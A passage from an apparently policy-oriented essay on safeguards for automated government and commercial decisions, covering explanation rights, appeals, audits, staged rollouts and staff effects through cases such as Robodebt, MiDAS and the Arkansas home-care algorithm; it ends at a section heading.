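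In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a woman who was refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment. It decided that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly because people can't contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and must show her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but a company must still explain its system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company also has to explain why the result it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

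Dun & Bradstreet argued that further details were trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the client may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Austria had a law that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with EU law because it fixed the outcome in advance.

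A short, simple explanation is probably what most clients need, but they can't easily tell whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula and her value for each factor, along with a year's worth of scores from the same calculation to check them against. The factors included her date of birth and sex, which she could not change. Under the ruling, an authority or a court can check the disputed details for her, but only if she persists. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision and the Court's answer. Later cases may go faster. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

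### Correcting the data and reaching a reviewer

The woman at the invented office may not need an appeal once she has the right explanation. If she can upload her payslip next to the figure it corrects, the software can decide again at once. The office also has to correct every copy of the figure it holds, or the 1,520 may reappear the next time she applies. When a figure comes from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau, the notice should name the source, because the lender may be unable to correct it.

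She does need an appeal if the office rejects her correction or if she disputes the rule. The person who hears it must have the authority to change the result and understand the system well enough to see that it might be wrong. In Idaho, a new formula cut funding for some disabled people's care by as much as 42% around 2011, and the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Richard Eppink, a lawyer on the case that followed, recalls that officials who heard appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results.

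Reviewers also need to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions on disputes with social media platforms in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content in question. The gap was worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. A system that can suspend an account should store the evidence for each suspension in a form that an outside reviewer can open.

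A user who wins may still not get the account back, since these rulings don't bind the platforms. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that 69% of people who took complaints about TikTok to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, got what they asked for, compared with fewer than 7% of those with complaints about Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, whose costs the platforms have to cover. User Rights first sends each complaint to the platform, which can reverse its decision before there is a ruling. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, so many disputes seem to need only a second look from the platform.

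Appeals also take time, an average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe, and few people could go that long without their only income. The simplest protection is to leave an existing payment running until the appeal ends. By the invented office's weights, a month without money is about six times as bad as a month of wrongful payment, so if at least one appellant in seven is eligible, continuing payments during appeals does less harm than stopping them. But if people who lose have to repay the money, those unsure of winning may not dare to appeal.

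### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Nurses decided how many hours of care each person got until 2016, when the state gave that decision to an algorithm. Nurses still interviewed people and entered their answers, but the algorithm put each person in a category that fixed their hours, and nobody reviewed the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers who fought the cuts, reports that they affected about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the program.

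People learned that the state had cut their care, but not why. When they asked, the nurses blamed the computer. Only about 60 of the answers affected how much care a person received, and for some people a one-point difference on one of them could change it by dozens of hours a month. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them clients of the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas, which argued their cases on procedural grounds.

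The errors surfaced only when Legal Aid took the state to federal court. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, whose organisation had designed the algorithm, to use the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, to work out her category. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation. The company that installed it had chosen a version that ignored problems related to diabetes, and Fries later reported that this had harmed about 19% of recipients. He disputes that it was an error, since New York uses the same version. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

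An ordinary appeal was unlikely to reveal either fault, because a reviewer who saw only the program's output could not have noticed it. De Liban found the first fault by asking someone to show how one woman's answers led to her hours. If the state had been required to send every client the same kind of explanation, it would probably have found that fault itself.

In a separate state case, recipients alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that preserved the plaintiffs' care while the case continued, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a judge then barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The court lifted the ban after the state properly adopted a new rule, according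 to Justia's 2019 summary of the same case.

The state's next system found 30% of recipients ineligible for any care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that many of them lost it immediately, before they could appeal, although the lawyers had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. One lawsuit alleged that officials were cutting care even for people who had already appealed. It was brought for Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia whose help had fallen from 33 hours a week to 24, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In 2023 the state agreed to change its procedures and pay $460,000 to settle a case over reduced and terminated care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

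### Few people appeal, and many of them win

In Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. These figures include denials by people as well as by software.

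Users of online platforms in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The Commission gives no total for the decisions users could have appealed, but Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million reported decisions from just eight platforms for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. At that rate, the eight platforms would make about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, so users probably appeal fewer than one in ten. The comparison is rough because volumes change and the researchers found problems in every platform's data.

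People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a doctor may not bother with a hopeless one, so a high success rate on appeal doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong. Suppose that 702 of the people whom the invented office refused appeal, and that officials decide every appeal correctly and find for 420 of them. About 60% of the appeals succeed, but the total number of wrongful refusals could still vary widely.

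| Invented office | If 7% of refusals are wrong | If 35% of refusals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 30,300 | 30,300 |
| Wrongful refusals | 2,100 | 10,500 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 420 (20%) | 420 (4%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 282 (1%) | 282 (1.4%) |
| Successful appeals | 420 of 702 | 420 of 702 |

A low success rate for appeals can also make decisions seem more accurate than they are. In Arkansas, fewer than 5% of the 196 appeals succeeded while the software was getting hundreds of people's hours wrong.

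*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that when an organisation reverses a decision on the original evidence, it admits a mistake. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, whoever chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistaken. A small number of reversals doesn't show that few decisions were wrong, because wronged users may not have appealed. All three writers work at Meta, and their argument is theoretical, with no data from any platform.

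About 9% of all Medicare Advantage denials are successfully appealed. That figure isn't a firm minimum for the insurers' error rate, because some of the original requests may have lacked documents, according to KFF. An insurer may have been right to deny a request on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment and had to wait for it.

### Do appeals help the wrong people?

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq extends his doubts about human reviewers to individual appeals, because reviewers may add errors and better-off people are more likely to appeal. One of his examples is the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic and gave 175,000 students estimated grades. If wealthy parents appealed against low grades their children deserved, fallible officials would raise some of those grades, while students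 from poorer families would keep their unfairly low ones. Huq would rather have an auditor or ombudsman check how well the whole system works.

Whether appeals add errors depends on who appeals and how easily officials give in. Suppose officials at the invented office correct half of the wrongful refusals appealed to them and mistakenly reverse 3% of the rightful ones, like the reviewers in the earlier examples. With the 702 appellants in the first column of the table, they would correct 210 wrongful refusals and create about 8 wrongful grants. Appeals would add errors only if rightly refused appellants outnumbered wrongly refused ones by about 17 to 1. If officials reversed 15% of rightful refusals, the ratio would only have to exceed about 3.3 to 1, which is quite possible. Even then, appeals could still reduce the total harm, because the office counts a wrongful refusal as ten times as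 bad as a wrongful grant. The objection that appeals add errors is stronger for exam grades, since university places are limited and an undeserved grade may take a place from somebody else.

Another of Huq's examples suggests that people can reduce the errors of a very bad tool. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which alone labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false. When people made the decision with the system's help, about 44% of the fraud labels were false. That is still a terrible error rate, and the people may have had different cases.

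Huq's point about the better-off is harder to answer, though he presents it only as likely and cites no figures. Suppose 40% of wrongly refused people with regular incomes appeal to the invented office, but only 10% of those with irregular incomes do, and officials decide every appeal correctly. They would then reverse 280 of the 700 wrongful refusals among people with regular incomes, and 140 of the 1,400 among those with irregular incomes. Both groups would benefit, but eligible people with irregular incomes, who were 26 times as likely as others to be wrongly refused, would be 39 times as likely to remain wrongly refused after appeals.

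Free help with appeals would narrow this gap. If it raised the irregular-income group's rate of appeal to 40%, the ratio would fall back to 26, its level before any appeals, but the software's errors would still fall unequally on the two groups. Removing the fee may not make access equal, because people also have to know they can appeal, understand the decision and find the time.

Officials could re-examine every refusal soon after it takes effect, without waiting for anyone to complain. At 20 minutes a file, that would correct about one wrongful refusal every ten hours. Reviewing only the 702 appeals would take 234 hours and correct 210 refusals, nearly one an hour, because people with good cases tend to appeal. A compromise is to re-examine only refusals that a small mistake could have caused, such as those with a recorded income within 5% of the limit. Officials would then check the case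 of the woman with the 1,520 even if she never opened her letter, but they would miss a seasonal worker whose income the software had doubled.

One successful appeal can correct many wrongful refusals if the office reopens similar cases. Suppose that worker appeals and wins, and the official finds that the software had treated her best month's pay as her usual income. The office can then search for every refusal with the same mistake. If the mistake accounts for 1,000 of the 1,400 wrongful refusals in her group, correcting them all cuts the group's rate of wrongful refusal from 28% to 8%. Reopening cases is the best reply to Huq, because people too poor or too busy to appeal benefit from someone else's case. To find those cases, the office has to record the data and software version that produced each refusal, and officials have to record what went wrong as well as the reversal.

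The organisation must also be willing to pay people who never complained. After Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts. The state itself had not known about the error, so its clients could hardly have raised it. Another official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". Without audits, even a willing organisation can reopen cases only after someone affected has appealed and won, so it still needs the audits Huq recommends to find faults that affect only people who never appeal.

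## Finding and stopping errors repeated across many cases

An official who misreads payslips harms only the applicants on one desk. Software that misreads a type of payslip repeats the mistake for everyone who has one, until somebody stops it. The number of people harmed is roughly:

adverse decisions per day × share made wrong × days until someone stops them

The hypothetical benefits office refuses about 83 people a day. If an update makes 20% of those refusals wrong and the office takes 60 days to stop the errors, the software wrongly refuses about 1,000 people. Halving the number of daily refusals, the error rate or the time taken to stop the errors would halve that total.

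### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded repayments from benefit recipients it claimed to have overpaid. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

The department had compared recipients' declared incomes with tax records for years. It used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with large mismatches and give them to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. The department demanded money only after this review.

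Robodebt took the officers out of most cases. A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient didn't reply, or only confirmed the income in the tax records, software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, later investigated the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

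The central fault was spreading the income evenly, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. The software would average her income over 26 fortnights and record A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. If that income would have cut her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the software would calculate a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty, even though she owes nothing.

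Students were especially likely to have such a year because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide (The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*).

In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Many of the supposed debts were years old, and people had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, so the department could expect to use averaging on most people. It fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. The last part of the trial had involved about 1,000 recipients, but the department then began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

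Officials had several warnings.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News media reported false debts and a suicide, and a national welfare body wrote to the minister | The department paused the system to make repairs, then resumed averaging |
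| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The department dealt with those cases one by one and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice stated that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

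The fault became public about four months after the full launch, and the government took almost three more years to stop the scheme. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and could have shortened the delay, but concluded that the system's rules reflected the law and that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled a partner department in 2015. Individual appeals also did little to expose the fault, since by Carney's estimate only about one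 debt in 2,000 reached the external tribunal.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Automation seems to explain the scale of the harm, but averaging a year's income across fortnights would have been just as wrong if officers had done it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version that also relied on the tax records when people didn't respond. An officer who has to divide a student's annual income by 26 gets the same A$1,000 as the software. The old process was safer because officers asked for evidence of what people had earned and when.

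In 2020 the Australian government cancelled Robodebt debts totalling A$1.751 billion and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It also settled a class action for A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. These payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

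Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and the new one can refer widespread problems to ministers and department heads. A department then has three months to report what it has done. Carney thinks this is a considerable advance but not enough, because the tribunal can refer only the problems it sees. For example, it didn't detect the unlawful automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments.

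### Michigan's MiDAS

MiDAS, the Michigan system that falsely accused unemployed people of fraud, made about 40,000 accusations by itself between October 2013 and August 2015.

Estimates of the error rate differ. In February 2016 the state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, which Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports as a 92% error rate. But appeals aren't a random sample, so the rate among everyone accused may have been lower. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives a peak of 93%. The figure Huq uses, about 85%, is probably the most informative because it covers all the accusations that MiDAS made alone.

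If the accusations came at a steady pace, the system made about 57 a day for 700 days. Because 85% were false, it wrongly accused about 34,000 people. Stopping it after 60 days would have reduced that to about 2,900. An official who checked just three accusations chosen at random would have had a 99.7% chance of finding a false one. Carr reports that when lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

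The state took people's wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt. The state later reimbursed people for lost benefits, and in January 2024 a court approved a US$20 million settlement for further damage. Few of those accused received a share. Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people whose money the state first seized on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people eligible, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

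### How many cases to audit

A random audit can find faults that nobody has complained about. Officials draw decided cases at random and work out each one again from the evidence. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one wrong decision is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 2% of decisions are wrong, auditors who check 150 cases have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, they need to check about 3,000 cases to have the same chance. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate number of cases needed. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half, they need twice as many cases.

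At 20 minutes each, auditing 150 cases takes 50 hours and auditing 3,000 takes 1,000 hours. The larger audit may not be worthwhile at the hypothetical office, where a one-in-a-thousand fault would affect about 30 refusals a year. But a fault that is rare overall may be common in a small group. If the software misreads one in ten payslips from people paid every four weeks, auditing 30 of their cases gives a 96% chance of finding an error.

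One wrongful refusal would be weak evidence of a fault at the invented office, because 7% of its refusals are wrong even when the software works as usual. The office has to check whether errors have become more frequent. In a sample of 150 refusals, auditors would expect 10 or 11 errors normally and 30 after the faulty update. If they raised an alarm at 20 or more errors, they would catch the update about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm on less than 1% of normal samples.

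Auditing five refusals a day would produce a sample of 150 in a month and take about a third of one official's time. The faulty update would then wrongly refuse about 500 people instead of 1,000.

Auditors also need evidence the software didn't use. If they had checked only Robodebt's sums, they would have divided A$26,000 by 26, got A$1,000 and found no error. The student's payslips would have shown the fault. The Ombudsman's 2017 conclusion had much the same weakness, because he accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the system had.

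### Releasing a system in stages

The office could at first let the updated software decide only one application in ten, while the old version decides the rest. The new version would then refuse about eight people a day, and officials could re-examine each day's refusals in under three hours. They would have re-examined 150 cases after 18 days.

| Faulty update at the invented office | Refusals a day | Days until someone stops it | People wrongly refused |
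|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 83 | 60 | About 1,000 |
| Five refusals audited a day | 83 | 30 | About 500 |
| One application in ten, every refusal audited | 8.3 | 18 | About 30 |

Launching a system in stages only helps if a bad result can stop the launch. Robodebt had pilots, a manual version and a limited release, but the department went ahead with known problems unresolved. It had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the full launch. Amsterdam ended its welfare-fraud project when the pilot went badly. An office should decide before each stage which results would stop the launch, because by the end of the stage managers may have already promised the savings.

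A trial can also miss seasonal faults. A trial in July, for example, wouldn't include people who have just finished a temporary Christmas job.

### Alarms and limits

An alarm on refusal rates takes less work than an audit, because the office already knows how many people it refuses. But a single alarm for the whole office can miss a serious fault that affects only one group.

The invented office receives about 1,920 applications a week and refuses about 583. Suppose 140 of the applicants are paid every four weeks, and the office normally refuses 42 of them. An update makes the software treat four weeks' pay as two weeks' pay, which doubles their recorded income, and refusals in this group rise to 70. The office's overall refusal rate rises from 30.3% to 31.8%, which could easily happen by chance. The group's rate rises from 30% to 50%, which is far outside the usual variation.

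The office would have to set the alarms carefully. If it watched 100 groups and each group's alarm went off by chance one week in 40, staff would investigate two or three false alarms a week and might start to ignore them. A jump in refusals can also have an innocent cause, such as a pay rise that puts many people above the limit, so officials would still have to read some of the files.

An alarm that compares this week with last week can't detect a fault that was there from the start. For a new system, the office needs another comparison, such as staff decisions on the same cases. It could also track how many people don't respond. In Robodebt's pilots, most recipients made no contact, which should have been alarming because the scheme treated silence as grounds for a debt.

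A daily limit on adverse decisions takes effect even if nobody is monitoring the software. Suppose the invented office lets its software refuse at most 110 people a day, well above the usual 83. If a fault doubled refusals to 166, the 56 cases over the limit would go to officials, who would probably notice the same mistake in many of them. The limit would not catch an update that made more refusals wrong without increasing their number.

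If the department had limited Robodebt to 1,000 notices a week after September 2016, it would have contacted about 20,000 people by late January 2017. The online system had actually dealt with about 131,000, an estimate based on the 99,404 people with averaged debts, who made up 76% of the total.

### Stopping the system and undoing its effects

Somebody must have the authority to stop the system and a way to do it that staff have tested. That person shouldn't depend on the savings the system is supposed to produce. The test should measure the time from the order to stop until the last adverse effect, including effects from letters waiting in the post room and cases already with debt collectors.

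The office also has to know how it will handle new cases. If the hypothetical office could find about six more officials at short notice, it could stop automatic refusals and let automatic grants continue. Otherwise, it could make provisional payments until it repaired the software.

Governments can stop a system quickly when they want to. In November 2026, after press comparisons with Robodebt, Australia's Treasurer confirmed a pause in the tax office's letters about employers' unpaid pension contributions, according to *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026). The pause doesn't show that the letters were wrong, but briefly interrupting reminder letters does little harm compared with a false debt.

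Restarting an automated system needs as much care as stopping it. The department paused Robodebt in January 2017 and improved parts of it, but resumed with income averaging still in place. An office should therefore write down the conditions a system must meet before it restarts, and have someone outside the project confirm that it meets them.

Some systems are so expensive to change that a government keeps using them despite a known fault. Carney writes that the British government refused to change Universal Credit after adverse findings about how it treated people with irregular earnings. The government argued in part that rebuilding the system would cost too much. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring, before it buys a system, that staff be able to change any rule within a set time.

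Delaying the effects of adverse decisions gives the other safeguards time to work. Suppose a fault makes the invented office's software wrongly stop 10 existing payments a day, and the office finds it after 45 days. If each stop takes effect immediately, 450 people lose money. If each takes effect after 30 days, only the 150 people whose stops were ordered in the first 15 days lose money, because the office can cancel the other stops in time. A delay longer than the time it takes to find a fault would protect everyone, but the public would have to fund payments during the delay even when the software was right to stop them.

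An office that can't delay a decision can at least avoid effects that are hard to undo. In Michigan, refunds didn't return the homes that people had lost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian benefits agency generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. An agency could go further and have an official confirm each automated debt before the agency takes wages or sends in debt collectors, because people who don't understand a debt letter may never dispute the debt.

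To undo a fault, an office also needs records that let it reopen similar cases after an appeal. Australia's department hadn't marked which of its tribunal cases came from Robodebt, so, according to Carney, staff had to search debt files by hand for earnings that were suspiciously identical from one fortnight to the next.

### When many institutions use the same system

A fault can spread further if several institutions share a system. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only one in 1,000 of these applicants. If they use the same model, data and threshold, all three refuse the same 10%. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who examined one lender at a time would see no difference.

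The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary rejections raise a moral problem when they are repeated across employers. People rejected by one employer for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use software that rejects them for the same reason, it can shut them out of a whole line of work. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this as a bottleneck on opportunity. According to the paper, few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and many new systems adapt the same large pre-trained models.

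*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a way to measure how much different systems' failures fall on the same people. Researchers divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share they would expect if the failures were independent. If three lenders use one model that fails 10% of applicants, the result is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. A high result doesn't prove that the lenders share a system, because someone with almost no financial records is hard for any model to assess.

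*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even when that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one organisation using it alone. Roughly, if every employer uses the same ranking, they all overlook the same good candidate, whereas one of them may notice her if they use separate rankings, even if each is a little worse.

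Raghavan has since co-written a more sceptical paper. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes systematic exclusion more likely. They also argue that an organisation could combine many different algorithms into a single one that performs at least as well as they do separately. For example, the three lenders could share a system that runs three different models and approves anyone at least one model would accept.

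Their reply shows that sharing doesn't have to cause exclusion, but lenders who buy the same product to save money may have little reason to pay for three models. The danger also depends on what people are applying for. If 100 employers have one vacancy each and 150 people apply, 50 will go without a job whichever software the employers use, although a shared ranking may leave out the same 50 next time. The number of loans isn't fixed, so a shared fault can increase the number of people who get none.

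Public benefits are a more extreme case, since people can't apply to a rival agency instead. But institutions that share software need to find a fault only once if they tell each other about it. They can also offer refused applicants a second assessment based on different evidence. For example, an official could look at bank statements instead of a credit score.

### What outsiders can find

Journalists, researchers and charities can also look for faults, but they need to know that a system exists and have something to check. They can find out about systems from a public register, then check the published rules and figures.

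| What an agency publishes | What an outsider could discover |
|---|---|
| Which decisions software makes, and under which law | The law has changed and now requires an official's judgement |
| The rule for calculating income | The software divides annual income by 26 |
| Monthly refusals for each group | Refusals of people paid every four weeks jumped after an update |
| The size of each audit and the errors it found | How high the error rate could be |

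A small audit can make a bad system look good. If an agency finds no errors in 20 random cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Finding no errors in 150 cases would lower that limit to about 2%.

Publishing the rules for automated decisions can help people cheat, which can be a good reason to keep some fraud checks secret. But publishing Robodebt's rule would only have shown people that it was wrong. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language how their automated decisions work and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Outsiders need someone with access to the files because an agency that publishes figures about itself can choose what to count.

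Australia has been slow to act on this. Carney reports that departments have inconsistently followed a policy requiring statements about their use of AI, and that no single website collects these statements. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose that they use software for significant decisions about people, but not to explain how it works. Such a notice about Robodebt would have disclosed that a computer was involved, which recipients already knew by early 2017, but not that the system used income averaging.

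An independent member of parliament introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require risk assessments and explanations of automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government had signalled in July that it would regulate such decisions itself, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in September that the government still hadn't committed to introducing safeguards.

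## Effects on staff and on workers managed by software

Staff often learn of a fault before auditors do, because clients complain to them first. But once software makes the decisions, staff may not be able to see why it refused someone, let alone change the result. Workers managed by software are in much the same position as benefits clients, because software decides whether they can keep earning.

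### Where the caseworker's judgement goes

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that automating decisions moves discretion from the officials who meet clients to the people who design the system.

Dutch student grants are one example. For decades, officials decided which students were gifted and poor enough to deserve a grant, and how large it should be. Most knew their students, and some phoned to ask how they were getting on. Officials also estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. Their decisions could be arbitrary. Girls might receive less than boys because they could sew their own clothes, and when the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

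When computers arrived in the mid-1960s, they at first only stored information and printed the officials' decisions. As computers took over more of the work, the department had to define its criteria more formally. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a "screen-level" bureaucracy, where officials still deal with citizens but fill in fixed forms and follow digital decision trees. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software makes nearly all the decisions. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the account to organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

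In the hypothetical benefits office, an official could look at a seasonal worker's payslips and decide whether her latest month or her average month was a fairer measure of her income. The designer of the automated system makes that choice once for all 5,000 eligible people with irregular incomes, and may never meet any of them.

Moving discretion from caseworkers to software designers has advantages. If a program gave girls smaller grants, an auditor could find the rule in its code. But governments built their checks on discretion around the caseworker. Superiors had to sign decisions, legal staff reviewed them and courts heard appeals. A superior who signs today's refusals has no control over the designer who defined "income" two years ago, and a court that hears one appeal may not learn that the same definition affected thousands of other people. An agency therefore needs to record who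 made each such choice and why, and have someone outside the design team approve it.

### Relief from routine work

Many officials would happily give up routine tasks such as adding figures from payslips, but the time software saves benefits staff only if they can spend it on work they value. Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality, began automating welfare decisions in 2017, partly so that caseworkers could spend more time helping people find jobs. When another municipality, Kungsbacka, tried to copy the system, most of its caseworkers resigned in protest.

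Better evidence exists about software that helps staff without replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the most experienced staff became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often. These workers could ignore the suggestions and still dealt with every customer, so the study provides little evidence about staff whom software has cut out of the decision.

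Full automation also changes which clients staff talk to. When staff decided every application at the invented office, they approved 68,700 of 100,000 people, so they mostly gave good news. When software decides, the people it approves have little reason to phone, and staff may spend the whole day talking to people it has refused. The Arkansas nurses had an even harder job, because they could tell disabled people only that the computer had cut their care.

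### Taking the blame for a machine

People close to an automated system may take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Faced with many alarms at once, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the recurring clog that set off the accident, and chose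 not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators.

She also discusses an Uber test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

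In a benefits office, the official who performs a token review is the most exposed to blame, because every refusal carries that official's name. Removing the reviewer may only shift the blame to someone else close to the decision, such as a clerk who typed 1,520 instead of 1,250. The clerk made a mistake, but the people who decided that one unchecked typing error could deprive someone of a benefit had far more power to prevent the harm.

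### Losing the skill to take over

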